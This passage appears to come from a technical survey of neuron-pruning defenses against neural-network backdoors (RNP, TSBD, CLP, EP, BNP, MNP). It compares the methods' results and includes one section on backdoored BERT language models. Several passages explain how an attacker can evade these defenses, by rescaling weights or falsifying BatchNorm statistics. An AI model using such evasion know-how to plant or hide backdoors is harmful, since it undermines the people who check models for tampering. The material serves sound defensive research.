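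RNP removed fewer neurons on every attack, which probably helps explain its higher ACC. However, the ANP runs differ from those of Wu and Wang, who removed 233 neurons to repair a Blend network at their default settings, compared with 42 here. Wu and Wang also reached an ASR of 0.88% on the all-to-one version of the Dynamic attack, compared with 9.20% here. The two studies used different backdoored networks and chose the threshold differently, so some of RNP's advantage may come from the setup.

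The advantage was larger on ImageNet-12, a set of about 12,400 larger photographs in twelve classes. On a ResNet-34, again with 500 clean images, the results were:

| Attack | No repair | ANP | RNP |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 100.00 / 88.53 | 10.25 / 85.21 | 5.80 / 85.83 |
| Trojan | 100.00 / 89.79 | 7.48 / 87.41 | 0.59 / 89.30 |
| Blend | 99.90 / 89.44 | 6.21 / 86.40 | 5.54 / 86.89 |
| SIG | 73.78 / 88.18 | 25.53 / 52.52 | 15.20 / 84.15 |
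| Feature collision | 95.77 / 88.95 | 42.69 / 53.01 | 17.23 / 83.36 |

The average attack success rate was 8.87% after RNP and 18.43% after ANP. On SIG and feature collision, ANP cut accuracy by more than 35 points and still left much of the backdoor in place. RNP preserved most of the accuracy but did not fully remove these two backdoors either.

RNP also worked on all-to-all attacks, where no single class can dominate after unlearning. It reduced ASR to 1.24% on BadNets, 8.78% on Trojan and 11.56% on Blend, lower than ANP in all three cases. The explanation for the low masks can apply here too, because activating an all-to-all backdoor would still cause errors by shifting each image's predicted label to the next class.

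Li and colleagues also built two attacks meant to hide the backdoor neurons. In the first, the attacker trains the backdoored network to imitate the internal activity of a clean one. The ASR was 13.22% after RNP and 24.81% after ANP. In the second, the attacker runs RNP, perturbs the neurons it identifies and then fine-tunes the network. The ASR was 18.09% after RNP and 54.01% after ANP. An attacker who prepares for RNP can therefore keep part of the backdoor, though in these tests the same preparation worked better against ANP.

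### What each step contributes

Li and colleagues tested RNP's steps separately on five attacks. The last column of the table below shows the results when, instead of raising the loss, they fine-tuned the network on clean images with wrong labels taken from the unlearned network's predictions. Each entry gives ASR, then ACC.

| Attack | Unlearning only | Recovering only | Both (RNP) | Training on wrong labels |
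|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 0.00 / 40.50 | 100.00 / 93.39 | 0.20 / 92.22 | 3.64 / 80.58 |
| SIG | 0.38 / 29.49 | 90.61 / 94.57 | 0.43 / 94.62 | 0.73 / 93.78 |
| Clean-label | 0.44 / 11.82 | 100.00 / 93.84 | 8.87 / 91.92 | 4.00 / 71.12 |
| Dynamic | 0.00 / 31.20 | 99.85 / 91.26 | 15.24 / 90.18 | 76.06 / 83.33 |
| Feature collision | 7.52 / 18.23 | 100.00 / 94.41 | 1.80 / 90.93 | 17.33 / 80.23 |

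Recovering alone barely changed the network. Wu and Wang saw the same when they trained ANP's masks on the clean loss alone.

The first column is weaker evidence that recovering is necessary. Without learned masks, Li and colleagues pruned the neurons that changed least during unlearning, because they reasoned that unlearning changes only clean neurons. Lin and colleagues later got good results by targeting the weights that change most, so the low ACC in this column may come from pruning the wrong neurons.

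Li and colleagues also compared four pairings of the two steps on a BadNets network. Each step can act either on individual weights or on whole filters:

- Unlearning and recovering both on weights hardly affected the backdoor features.
- Unlearning and recovering both on filters hardly affected them either.
- Unlearning on filters and recovering on weights weakened the backdoor in deep layers but not in shallow ones.
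- Unlearning on weights and recovering on filters, which is RNP, removed it.

*Reconstructive Neuron Pruning for Backdoor Defense* concludes that recovering has to be coarser than unlearning, because recovering the individual weights would reverse the damage done by unlearning. Later results by some of the same researchers make this less certain. In *Expose Before You Defend*, unlearning followed by ordinary fine-tuning of the weights cut the ASR of a BadNets ResNet-18 to 1.72%, with an ACC of 88.22%, while fine-tuning without unlearning left the ASR at 22.13%. Whether recovering the weights reverses the damage may depend on the learning rate and duration of the recovery.

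The last ablation restricts the masks to one of ResNet-18's four blocks of layers, against BadNets:

| Masks in | Neurons pruned | ASR (%) | ACC (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Block 1 (nearest the image) | 56 | 9.98 | 73.37 |
| Block 2 | 67 | 9.40 | 88.60 |
| Block 3 | 62 | 9.01 | 93.10 |
| Block 4 (nearest the output) | 55 | 6.50 | 93.61 |
| All blocks | 41 | 0.20 | 92.22 |

Applying masks to all the blocks removed the backdoor while pruning the fewest neurons. Among single blocks, the deepest gave the best result and kept all of the network's accuracy. But Wu and Wang, and Chai and Chen, had found that masks in an early layer worked best on smaller networks. Li and colleagues suggest that the backdoor's effect builds up from layer to layer. Alternatively, the damage from unlearning may vary with depth, making the masks more reliable in some layers than in others. Either way, a defender cannot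 safely assume that backdoor neurons sit in early layers.

### Why more clean images can make RNP worse

RNP can lose much more accuracy when the defender has more clean images, whereas ANP and AWM lose less. Li and colleagues tested RNP with between 250 and 5,000 images on five attacks. ASR usually fell as the number of images grew, but so did ACC. ACC fell most on Dynamic and the clean-label attack, from nearly 90% to below 30%.

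Li and colleagues conjecture that these two triggers cover the whole image and are easy to confuse with clean features, so unlearning on more data leads RNP to mistakenly prune clean neurons. The number of gradient steps may matter more. With batches of 128, one pass takes four steps on 500 images and forty on 5,000. The published log shows one accuracy check per pass. Even with four steps between checks, ACC once fell from 75.86% to 40.16%, so with forty, unlearning could go far past the stopping point before the next check.

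The paper's own test of longer unlearning supports this. Going from 10 to 15 passes lowered ACC substantially on four of five attacks and did not reduce ASR further. If too many steps are the problem, a defender could avoid it by checking accuracy after every batch or by lowering the learning rate.

Lin and colleagues also found that RNP did not defend well with 2,500 images, so they gave it 250. In *InstantForget* (2026), which used BackdoorBench's software, RNP ran on only six of the twelve planned combinations of trigger and random seed. ACC fell to about 10%, and ASR on BadNets stayed at 100%. An unlearned network has roughly these figures before recovery, so they probably reflect a failed run more than the method's real performance. BackdoorBench uses 10% of the clean training data by default, and Li and colleagues saw ACC fall below 30% with that amount.

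### Using the unlearned network to find the backdoor

ANP and AWM repair a network but don't identify the backdoor's target class. A defender can identify it with RNP by running clean images through the unlearned network and seeing which class it predicts most often. Li and colleagues tested this on ten attacks and found the correct class every time. Neural Cleanse, a trigger-reconstruction method, was correct 0% to 95% of the time, depending on the attack. When applied to the unlearned network, it was correct at least 90% of the time on every attack, and the reconstructed triggers looked more like the real ones.

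These tests used only backdoored networks, so they don't show how often a clean network would also end up predicting one class after unlearning. A defender would need to know that before treating such a result as proof of a backdoor.

Older repair methods can also work better when applied to the unlearned network. On the same ten attacks, fine-pruning left an average ASR of about 50% when applied to the original networks and 4% when applied to the unlearned ones.

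Li, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Expose Before You Defend*, developed these uses into a general procedure: first suppress the network's ordinary behaviour, then apply whatever detector or repair the defender prefers. They compared four ways to do the first step and scored each by

$$\frac{\overline{\text{ASR}}-\overline{\text{ACC}}}{\overline{\text{ASR}}},$$

with both averages taken over the passes of the procedure. A score near 1 means that ACC collapsed while the backdoor kept working. Over ten attacks, unlearning scored 0.92, adversarial weight perturbation 0.88, fine-tuning on random labels 0.76 and pruning 0.64. Unlearning and weight perturbation come out close together, as one would expect if both expose the backdoor through the same fragility.

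Their version of unlearning also stops if the loss exceeds a cap $\gamma$ of 40, to keep the network from collapsing. The printed objective mistakenly maximizes $|L-\gamma|$, which would lower the loss because $L$ starts near 0. Minimizing $|L-\gamma|$ gives the behaviour they describe.

Unlearning before repair improved the average result over the ten attacks for every repair method tested on CIFAR-10. Anti-backdoor learning here means reconstructing a trigger and training the network to stop responding to it.

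| Repair | On the original network, ASR / ACC (%) | After unlearning, ASR / ACC (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 38.29 / 92.20 | 6.88 / 89.69 |
| ANP | 9.61 / 91.92 | 2.73 / 90.91 |
| Anti-backdoor learning | 37.57 / 86.04 | 10.68 / 90.81 |
| Mask recovery and pruning, as in RNP | 7.53 / 91.04 | 1.37 / 91.40 |

The gain for fine-tuning may occur because unlearning makes dormant backdoor neurons active on clean images, so they receive a gradient and fine-tuning can weaken them.

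In the last row, mask recovery without unlearning left the ASR at only 7.53%, but in the ablations for RNP the same step left it above 90% on every attack. *Expose Before You Defend* doesn't explain the difference, so it is unclear how much of RNP's success depends on unlearning.

Unlearning also improved STRIP, a detector that looks for triggered images while the network is in use. STRIP lays other pictures over an input and checks whether the prediction stays the same, since a trigger tends to keep working under the overlay. The probability that STRIP ranks a random triggered image as more suspicious than a random clean one rose from 53.91% to 90.94% on average over the ten attacks, where guessing gives 50%.

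The procedure also works on text, but less well. *Expose Before You Defend* tested it against six attacks on the language model BERT, with the masks on BERT's normalization layers. The triggers included rare words, inserted sentences and particular sentence structures. ONION, the other defense in the table, deletes input words that look out of place and leaves the model unchanged. The figures are average ASR in percent.

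| Dataset | ONION | Fine-tuning | Unlearning, recovering and pruning |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 (film reviews) | 41.35 | 43.12 | 24.09 |
| IMDB (film reviews) | 40.13 | 23.12 | 21.93 |
| Twitter | 64.40 | 33.75 | 16.98 |
| AG's News | 45.51 | 22.94 | 18.67 |

The method had the lowest average ASR on all four datasets, though it barely beat fine-tuning on IMDB. An ASR of about 20% is much higher than on images. Some of it may be ordinary error, because a two-class model that misclassifies a negative review labels it positive. But ACC on SST-2 was about 89%, so ordinary error probably explains only part of the 24% ASR there. ASR was highest for a sentence-structure trigger on Twitter (42.98%) and an attack on SST-2 that plants a trigger word layer by layer (41.47%).

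### Choosing weights by how much unlearning changes them

Lin and colleagues drop the recovering step and use the weight changes from unlearning directly. They compared unlearning on clean images with unlearning on triggered images, which a real defender doesn't have. If a neuron's weights changed a lot in one case, they tended to change a lot in the other, so a defender can look for backdoor neurons by unlearning on clean images.

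Their method, two-stage backdoor defense (TSBD), scores each neuron $k$ by the total change in its weights,

$$\text{NWC}_k = \sum_i \big|\hat\theta_{k,i}-\theta_{k,i}\big|,$$

where $\theta$ and $\hat\theta$ are the weights before and after unlearning. It then works as follows:

1. Unlearn the clean images until ACC falls to 10%, with a learning rate a hundred times lower than RNP's.
2. Select the 15% of neurons with the highest scores.
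3. Among all the weights of those neurons, find the 70% that changed most and set them to zero in the original network.
4. Fine-tune the whole network for 20 passes, with a penalty on the size of the gradient:

$$L(\theta)+\lambda\,\lVert\nabla L(\theta)\rVert_2.$$

Like AWM, TSBD acts on single weights instead of whole neurons. Zeroing whole neurons until ASR reached about 0 left the BadNets network with an ACC of 69.53%, while zeroing selected weights left it with 80.94%. Fine-tuning then raised ACC to around 91% but brought back some of the backdoor. On Blend, ASR rose from 0 to 6.39% with ordinary fine-tuning and to 2.61% with the penalty.

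On CIFAR-10, Lin and colleagues tested eight attacks on a slightly different ResNet-18, with 2,500 clean images for every method except RNP:

| Method | Average ASR (%) | Average ACC (%) |
|---|---|---|
| No repair | 97.29 | 91.34 |
| ANP | 36.53 | 91.02 |
| RNP (250 images) | 29.28 | 88.99 |
| I-BAU | 17.44 | 87.86 |
| TSBD | 2.18 | 91.70 |

RNP did far worse here than in the tests by Li and colleagues. It left ASR at 79.74% on Blend and had no effect on SIG, where ASR stayed at 98.27%. The Blend trigger also differed from theirs, using a cartoon picture instead of noise. RNP's smaller supply of images doesn't explain why it did worse than TSBD, which reached an average ASR of 2.93% with the same 250 images, although TSBD's ACC then fell to 86.42%, below RNP's.

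On Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 classes, RNP removed the BadNets backdoor but reduced ACC from 56.23% to 21.91%. TSBD kept ACC at 53.72%, with an ASR of 0.34%. On a VGG-19 trained on CIFAR-10, however, TSBD had a higher average ASR than ANP (5.06% versus 0.93%), though its ACC was almost four points higher.

Because TSBD fine-tunes and RNP doesn't, these results alone don't show that weight changes are the better way to find backdoor neurons. Lin and colleagues therefore ranked the neurons by how much each one's output changes when the trigger is present, and checked how many of the top neurons each method had selected. Weight changes matched that ranking better than ANP's or RNP's masks at every number of neurons they tried.

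The defender may not need clean images for this step. *Fusing Pruned and Backdoored Models* (2024) uses random noise for unlearning instead. In the first few unlearning steps, using noise lowers both ACC and ASR, while using clean images lowers only ACC. After more steps, the two kinds of unlearning have similar effects, and the weight changes from noise can also be used to identify the backdoor neurons.

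## Channel-Lipschitz pruning and other scores computed without mask training

*Data-free Backdoor Removal based on Channel Lipschitzness* (Zheng, Tang and colleagues, 2022) describes channel-Lipschitz pruning (CLP), which computes a score for each channel from the network's weights and removes the channels whose score is unusually high for their layer. CLP needs no images, not even noise, and trains no masks. The whole procedure takes a few seconds.

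### A limit on how strongly a channel can respond

The Lipschitz constant of a function $g$ limits how much a change in its input, such as a trigger, can change its output. It is the smallest number $L$ for which

$$\lVert g(x)-g(x')\rVert \le L\,\lVert x-x'\rVert$$

holds for every pair of inputs, where $\lVert\cdot\rVert$ is ordinary Euclidean length. If $L$ is 5, moving the input by a distance of 2 can move the output by at most 10.

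For a layer that computes $W\mathbf{h}+\mathbf{b}$, the Lipschitz constant is the spectral norm $\lVert W\rVert_2$, the largest factor by which $W$ can stretch a vector. The bias has no effect because it shifts both outputs equally. ReLU never moves two values further apart, so its constant is 1. When one function feeds another, the product of their constants is an upper bound on the constant of the combined function.

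A single neuron has one weight vector $\mathbf{w}_k$ instead of a matrix, and by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality it can amplify a change in its input by at most the length of that vector. Let $F_k^{(l)}$ be the function that leads from the image to neuron $k$ in layer $l$, before the ReLU. Its Lipschitz constant satisfies

$$\lVert F_k^{(l)}\rVert_{\text{Lip}} \le \lVert \mathbf{w}_k^{(l)}\rVert \prod_{i=1}^{l-1}\lVert W^{(i)}\rVert_2.$$

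The product of the earlier layers' spectral norms is the same for every neuron in layer $l$, so CLP can compare neurons within a layer by their own weights without computing it. For example, if there are two earlier layers with spectral norms of 2 and 1.5, a neuron with a weight norm of 3 has a limit of 9, and one with a weight norm of 1 has a limit of 3. The first limit is three times the second whatever the earlier layers contain. This also holds in a ResNet-18, whose shortcuts between layers make the simple product inexact, because the neurons in a layer still share the same input.

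CLP treats a convolution and the BatchNorm layer after it as one operation. With stored statistics, BatchNorm multiplies a channel by $\gamma_k/s_k$, so the score becomes

$$c_k = \frac{|\gamma_k|}{s_k}\,\lVert W_k\rVert_2.$$

A channel with a weight norm of 1, a scale $\gamma_k$ of 1 and a stored standard deviation of 0.25 has a score of 4. A channel that varied little during training can therefore get a high score even if its weights are small.

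Convolutions also require an approximation, because the exact matrix contains a copy of the filter for every position in the image. A 3×3 filter applied to 64 channels of 32×32 pixels has 576 weights, but its matrix has 1,024 rows and 65,536 columns, mostly zeros. Zheng and colleagues instead arrange the 576 weights in a matrix of 64 rows and 9 columns and use its spectral norm as $\lVert W_k\rVert_2$.

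This shortcut no longer gives an upper bound. For a 3×3 filter, the exact norm is between one and three times the approximate norm. The two are equal when the filter uses only one of its nine pixels, and the exact norm is almost three times as large when the filter averages all nine. Two channels with the same score can therefore differ almost threefold in their maximum response.

### Does the score find the channels that respond to the trigger?

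To check the score, Zheng and colleagues defined the trigger-activated change (TAC) of a channel. It is the average change in the channel's output when the trigger $T$ is added to an image:

$$\text{TAC}_k^{(l)} = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{x\in D}\big\lVert F_k^{(l)}(x)-F_k^{(l)}(T(x))\big\rVert_2.$$

Computing TAC requires the trigger, so it is a tool for researchers, not defenders. Zheng and colleagues plotted it against the limit above for each layer of a ResNet-18 with a BadNets backdoor. In some layers, a few channels had a far higher TAC than the rest, and most of these also had unusually high limits. They call the correlation strong but give no coefficient, and the plot covers only one network with one simple trigger.

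Some correlation would appear even if large weights had nothing to do with backdoors. Let $\mathbf{d}$ be the change that the trigger causes in a neuron's input. The neuron's own value changes by

$$\mathbf{w}_k^\top\mathbf{d} = \lVert\mathbf{w}_k\rVert\,\lVert\mathbf{d}\rVert\cos\theta,$$

where $\theta$ is the angle between the two vectors. Large weights make a neuron respond more to most changes, including harmless ones. The score leaves out the angle, which determines whether the neuron responds to this particular trigger. If $\mathbf{d}$ has length 2, a neuron with a weight norm of 3 at right angles to it does not respond at all, while a neuron with a weight norm of 1 in the same direction changes by 2. How well CLP repairs networks is therefore better evidence for the score than the plot is.

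CLP puts an upper bound on how much a channel's response can change when the image changes, while ANP measures how much the network's loss rises when the weights change. Zheng and colleagues argue that CLP's measure is closer to the nature of a backdoor, since a trigger is a change to the image. But CLP's score leaves out everything that happens after the channel, so CLP can remove a channel whose large responses have no effect on the prediction. The score also leaves out the bias, so a dormant channel and an active one with the same weights get the same score.

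The score also depends on how the weights are scaled, so an attacker who supplies the finished network can hide a channel. The attacker divides the channel's $\gamma$ and $\beta$ by 3 and multiplies the next layer's weights on that channel by 3. ReLU passes a positive factor through unchanged, so every prediction stays the same while the channel's score falls to a third. This works for any channel that feeds only one later layer. The scores of channels in that later layer may rise, but the attacker can often rescale those too.

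### The cut-off and the most it can remove

CLP prunes a channel if its score exceeds

$$\bar c + u\,s_c,$$

where $\bar c$ is the mean score in the layer, $s_c$ is the standard deviation of the scores, and $u$ is the only setting. Zheng and colleagues use $u=3$ on CIFAR-10 and $u=5$ on Tiny ImageNet, although the best value also differs between architectures. If the scores in a clean layer followed a normal distribution, about one channel in 740 would exceed the cut-off at $u=3$. That would be six or seven in a whole ResNet-18, so the rule should do little damage when there is no backdoor to find.

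If four channels in a layer of 64 have a score of 3 and the other sixty have a score of 1, the mean is 1.125 and the standard deviation is 0.484. The cut-off is then 2.58, and CLP removes the four high-scoring channels. If eight channels have a score of 3 and fifty-six have a score of 1, the mean rises to 1.25 and the standard deviation to 0.661, so the cut-off is 3.23 and CLP removes nothing. Raising the eight scores further does not change this result, because the mean and standard deviation also rise, and the eight channels stay 2.65 standard deviations above the mean.

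Cantelli's inequality, a general result about how much of a distribution can lie far above its mean, gives the limit for any set of scores. Suppose a share $p$ of the channels exceeds the cut-off, and these channels lie on average a distance $a$ above the mean. To balance them, the other channels must lie on average $pa/(1-p)$ below it. The variance is therefore at least

$$p\,a^2+(1-p)\left(\frac{pa}{1-p}\right)^2=\frac{p}{1-p}\,a^2.$$

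Since $a$ is greater than $u\,s_c$ and the variance is $s_c^2$, it follows that

$$p<\frac{1}{1+u^2}.$$

At $u=3$, CLP always removes less than 10% of a layer, or at most six channels out of 64. At $u=5$, the limit is 3.8%, or two channels out of 64. This limit protects clean accuracy, but CLP can completely miss a backdoor that occupies more of a layer, as it did with the eight channels. A defender could catch those eight by lowering $u$ to 2, at the risk of removing more of the useful channels elsewhere.

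### Results on CIFAR-10 and Tiny ImageNet

On CIFAR-10, Zheng and colleagues tested seven attacks on a ResNet-18 at a 10% poisoning rate. The other methods had 500 clean images. Neural attention distillation (NAD) fine-tunes a copy of the network, then trains the original to match the copy's internal attention maps. Each entry gives ACC, then ASR (excluding images of the target class), in percent.

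| Attack | No repair | NAD | ANP | CLP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 93.86 / 100.00 | 91.67 / 5.40 | 91.67 / 5.40 | 93.46 / 1.38 |
| BadNets, all-to-all | 94.60 / 93.89 | 92.86 / 1.33 | 90.29 / 86.22 | 93.69 / 1.06 |
| Trojan | 94.06 / 100.00 | 92.13 / 5.76 | 93.44 / 8.11 | 93.54 / 2.06 |
| Clean-label | 93.14 / 100.00 | 92.46 / 0.44 | 91.13 / 11.76 | 91.89 / 2.84 |
| Blend | 94.17 / 99.62 | 92.72 / 1.61 | 93.66 / 5.03 | 94.07 / 1.90 |
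| Input-aware | 93.87 / 97.91 | 93.52 / 10.61 | 93.52 / 10.61 | 92.78 / 9.88 |
| WaNet | 94.50 / 99.67 | 94.12 / 0.51 | 94.12 / 0.51 | 94.06 / 0.56 |
| Average, as printed | 94.03 / 98.72 | 92.78 / 4.30 | 92.54 / 18.23 | 93.36 / 2.81 |

CLP reduced average ASR to 2.81% and lowered ACC by only 0.67 points. Average ASR was 36.07% after fine-tuning and 39.29% after fine-pruning. CLP did worst on the input-aware attack, where almost 10% of triggered images were still classified as the target class.

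The comparison with NAD and ANP is less reliable because the two methods have identical figures, to two decimal places, on BadNets, input-aware and WaNet, which is almost certainly a copying error. The NAD entries are more likely to be wrong, since their ASR values average 3.67%, not the printed 4.30%, while ANP's printed average is correct. A later paper by the same researchers repeats ANP's figures for input-aware and WaNet but gives NAD an ASR of 19.45% and 3.05% on those attacks. It also gives ANP an ASR of 3.53% on BadNets, so ANP's BadNets entry may be wrong too.

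ANP's high average ASR comes mostly from the all-to-all attack. Without it, the average is 6.9% for ANP and 3.1% for CLP. Wu and Wang had used ANP to reduce the ASR of an all-to-all version of the input-aware attack to 0.86%, so ANP's failure here may be due more to the settings than to the method.

On Tiny ImageNet, whose images are 64 by 64 pixels, Zheng and colleagues dropped the all-to-all attack and added the sample-specific backdoor attack (SSBA), which generates a different trigger for each image. The methods that need data had 1,000 clean images. These are the averages over the seven attacks:

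| Repair | ACC (%) | ASR (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 63.43 | 97.47 |
| Fine-tuning | 58.91 | 55.93 |
| Fine-pruning | 58.95 | 47.21 |
| ANP | 60.91 | 17.62 |
| CLP | 62.39 | 1.89 |

CLP's lead over ANP again depends mainly on one attack. ANP left an ASR of 86.98% on WaNet, and without that attack ANP's average ASR would be about 6%. CLP again did worst against the input-aware attack, where ASR was 8.70% and ACC fell by 2.3 points.

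CLP repaired a CIFAR-10 network in 2.87 seconds on a CPU, while fine-tuning took 12.35 seconds and ANP 22.08 seconds on a GPU. A defender can therefore try many values of $u$ in a minute, but cannot measure how each one affects ACC without clean images.

Li, Jiang and Yi (2024) had mixed results when they tested CLP against ten attacks on CIFAR-10 in *Magnitude-based Neuron Pruning for Backdoor Defense*. Average ASR was about 4% on seven attacks, close to the original result, but it was 65.87% on feature collision, 58.82% on DFST and 60.56% on LIRA. They suggest that DFST and LIRA can produce backdoor filters with small weights, which would explain why a score based on weight size does not find them.

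CLP's default setting, $u=3$, is not safe for every backdoored network. Iwahana and colleagues tested it on CIFAR-10 and got an average ASR of 29.33% and an average ACC of 75.73%. The WaNet network had an ACC of 10.23% and an ASR of 100%, so it probably assigned almost every image to the target class. Excluding WaNet, average ASR was 15.2% and average ACC was 88.8%. BadNets still had an ASR of 33.10%, compared with 1.38% in the original CLP tests. The BadNets trigger in the new tests was a picture of a sunflower instead of a 3×3 patch, and it may have spread over more channels.

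### Looking for two groups of images inside a neuron

*Pre-activation Distributions Expose Backdoor Neurons* (Zheng, Tang and colleagues, 2022) proposes two scores based on the values a neuron produces before its ReLU. Unlike CLP's score, both depend on the inputs the neuron receives in practice. Over many images, an ordinary neuron's values roughly follow a bell curve. In a backdoor neuron, the values for triggered images form a second group away from those for clean images.

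Entropy-based pruning (EP) is for a defender who has the poisoned training set but does not know which images carry the trigger. It runs the whole set through the network, rescales each neuron's values to a variance of 1 and estimates their differential entropy,

$$h = -\int p(z)\log p(z)\,dz,$$

which measures how spread out the distribution $p$ is. Among all distributions with the same variance, the normal distribution has the highest entropy. Two separate groups have a lower one, so EP prunes neurons whose entropy is more than $u$ standard deviations below the layer's mean.

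If 10% of the images carry the trigger, and the trigger raises a neuron's value by ten times the ordinary standard deviation, the entropy is about 0.59, compared with 1.42 for a normal distribution. If 1% of the images carry the trigger, the entropy is about 1.13, so EP has a weaker signal when the attacker poisons fewer images.

BatchNorm statistics-based pruning (BNP) needs only the finished network and some clean images. During training, BatchNorm records the mean $\tilde\mu$ and standard deviation $\tilde s$ of each channel over clean and poisoned images together. The defender measures the same quantities on clean images, giving $\mu$ and $s$, and compares the two with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far apart two distributions are:

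$$D_{\text{KL}} = \log\frac{\tilde s}{s}+\frac{s^2+(\mu-\tilde\mu)^2}{2\tilde s^2}-\frac12.$$

For an unaffected channel, the two pairs of values agree and the divergence is close to 0. In the example with 10% triggered images, suppose the clean values have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. BatchNorm then records a mean of 1 and a variance of 10, so the divergence is about 0.75. BNP prunes channels whose divergence is more than $u$ standard deviations above the layer's mean. Both methods use the same kind of cut-off as CLP, so they also can never remove more than 10% of a layer at $u=3$.

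Across seven attacks on CIFAR-10, EP reduced average ASR to 2.5% and BNP reduced it to 3.2%, and each lowered ACC by about 0.4 points. ANP left average ASR at 20.7%, again largely because it failed on the all-to-all attack. BNP took 0.39 seconds, and ten clean images were enough for it to counter BadNets, Blend and the clean-label attack. The images do not need labels because BNP computes only averages and spreads.

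Refool, which uses a natural-looking reflection as its trigger, was the hardest attack for both methods. On Tiny ImageNet, EP left its ASR at 17.07% and BNP at 23.79%, although Zheng and colleagues write that their methods totally removed the backdoors. ANP reduced Refool's ASR to 0.21%. EP and BNP may have been less effective against Refool because a reflection shifts the neurons' values only slightly, so the clean and triggered groups overlap.

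BNP also depends on statistics that an attacker can falsify. At test time, BatchNorm computes only $\gamma(z-\tilde\mu)/\tilde s+\beta$. An attacker who supplies the finished network can replace $\tilde\mu$ and $\tilde s$ with values measured on clean images and adjust $\gamma$ and $\beta$ so that the output stays the same. There is then no mismatch for BNP to detect. This change does not affect CLP, because it leaves $\gamma/\tilde s$ unchanged.

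### Filters that are too large for what they do

Magnitude-based neuron pruning (MNP) uses weight size, as CLP does, but compares it with how useful a filter is on clean images. Training usually penalizes large weights, so a filter that has them should be important. Li and colleagues measured a filter's importance by how much the loss on clean images rises when they remove it. In backdoored networks, most backdoor filters had larger weights than clean filters of the same importance, presumably because some of those weights are used only to respond to the trigger.

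MNP does train masks, so it is closer to RNP than to CLP in how it works. It has three steps:

1. Unlearn clean images, as in RNP, with an added penalty on large weights. This shrinks filters that do ordinary work and leaves backdoor filters relatively large.
2. Learn masks between 0 and 1 on the damaged network $\hat\theta$. The objective charges each filter in proportion to its size:

$$\min_{m\in[0,1]^n} L(m\odot\hat\theta)+\lambda\sum_k m_k\,\lVert\theta_k\rVert_2.$$

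3. Learn a different set of masks, between 1 and 2, on the original network, with a reward for enlarging filters as long as the clean loss stays low. Filters that matter for ordinary classification get higher values.

MNP then adds the two masks for each filter and prunes the filters with the lowest sums. In step 2, the penalty for keeping a filter with a norm of 3 is three times that for a filter with a norm of 1, so the larger filter must reduce the clean loss by more to offset it. The masks from step 3 protect useful filters that step 2 would remove.

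Li and colleagues pruned 30 filters from each network. On the ten CIFAR-10 attacks, average ASR was 4.03% after MNP, 7.60% after RNP and 14.31% after ANP. DFST remained the most difficult attack, with an ASR of 20.40%. Li and colleagues report an average ACC loss of 2.19 points, but this was calculated from an incorrect average for the unrepaired networks. The individual results give a loss of about 0.7 points.

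The same comparison can reveal whether a network has a backdoor. Li and colleagues compute the rank correlation between the filters' size and importance, then compute it again after unlearning. If the second correlation is at most a fifth of the first, they report a backdoor. In their tests, this method correctly identified backdoored models 98% of the time, compared with 51% for Neural Cleanse.

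### Comparing features with a recovered trigger

*Contrastive Neuron Pruning for Backdoor Defense* pairs clean images with each other and with images that carry a reconstructed trigger. To separate clean from triggered features more clearly, it uses contrastive learning, which trains features to be similar within matching pairs and different within mismatched ones. It then prunes the BatchNorm channels that respond most differently to the two kinds of pair. This removes only about 1% of the neurons, or roughly 48 in a ResNet-18. How well it chooses neurons is limited by the quality of the reconstructed trigger, and triggers that vary from image to image are hard to reconstruct.

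### Estimating TAC without the trigger

Iwahana and colleagues estimate TAC itself, but only for the features that reach the final layer. They look for one shift $\mathbf{r}_k$ that moves every clean image into class $k$ when they add it to the image's features $g(x_i)$. With $\mathbf{v}_j$ for the final layer's weights for class $j$, the smallest such shift solves

$$\min_{\mathbf{r}_k}\ \tfrac12\lVert\mathbf{r}_k\rVert^2\quad\text{subject to}\quad(\mathbf{v}_k-\mathbf{v}_j)^\top\big(g(x_i)+\mathbf{r}_k\big)\ge0$$

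for every image $i$ and every other class $j$. With 2,500 images and ten classes, this gives 22,500 conditions for each $k$. But only the image furthest from satisfying each comparison matters, so nine conditions are enough. The problem is convex, which means that a standard solver finds the best shift without the uncertainties of ANP's or AWM's search.

The defender solves this for every class and checks whether one shift is unusually short. A backdoor lets a small shift move any image into the target class, so the shift for that class should be the shortest. In six backdoored CIFAR-10 networks, the target class's shift was 2.35 to 2.92 standard deviations shorter than the mean, and the next shortest was at most 0.55 below the mean. In a clean network, the shortest was 1.48 below the mean. Iwahana and colleagues set the cut-off at 2 standard deviations.

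Cantelli's inequality applies here as well. With ten classes, no value can lie more than 3 standard deviations below the mean, so 2.92 is close to the maximum. Two classes can never both lie more than 2 standard deviations below the mean, so the method cannot identify two target classes at once at this cut-off. Iwahana and colleagues leave networks with several target classes to future work.

They then fine-tune the network to classify the images correctly with and without the target-class shift. On CIFAR-10, this reduced average ASR from 99.71% to 2.43%, while ACC fell from 93.73% to 92.24%. ASR remained highest for BadNets with the sunflower trigger, at 10.88%.

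Pruning with the same estimate worked much worse, leaving average ASR at 46.02% and lowering ACC to 90.69%. Ordinary fine-tuning afterwards restored ACC but left ASR at 47.87%. Pruning may have done worse because the estimate, though it agreed well with TAC, covers only the last set of features, whereas fine-tuning can also change the layers that detect the trigger. *Logit Margin Repulsion for Backdoor Defense* (Yang, 2026) also retrains the network to weaken the backdoor class, and only then prunes selected channels.

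## How the methods compare across attacks, poisoning rates and architectures

Researchers who propose a new pruning method usually compare it with ANP, so several papers give results for ANP on the same attacks. The table lists ASR after ANP, in percent, from the papers that introduced ANP, CLP and RNP. All three used CIFAR-10, a ResNet-18 and 500 clean images.

| Attack | ANP paper (2021) | CLP paper (2022) | RNP paper (2023) |
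|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 0.45 | 5.40* | 0.53 |
| Blend | 0.46 | 5.03 | 0.50 |
| Trojan | – | 8.11 | 1.00 |
| Clean-label | 3.98 | 11.76 | 15.20 |
| SIG | 0.28 | – | 1.19 |
| Input-aware, all-to-one | 0.88 | 10.61* | 9.20 |
| WaNet | – | 0.51* | 13.14 |
| BadNets, all-to-all | – | 86.22 | 6.16 |

The asterisks mark the entries that are identical to those for NAD in the CLP paper and may be copying errors.

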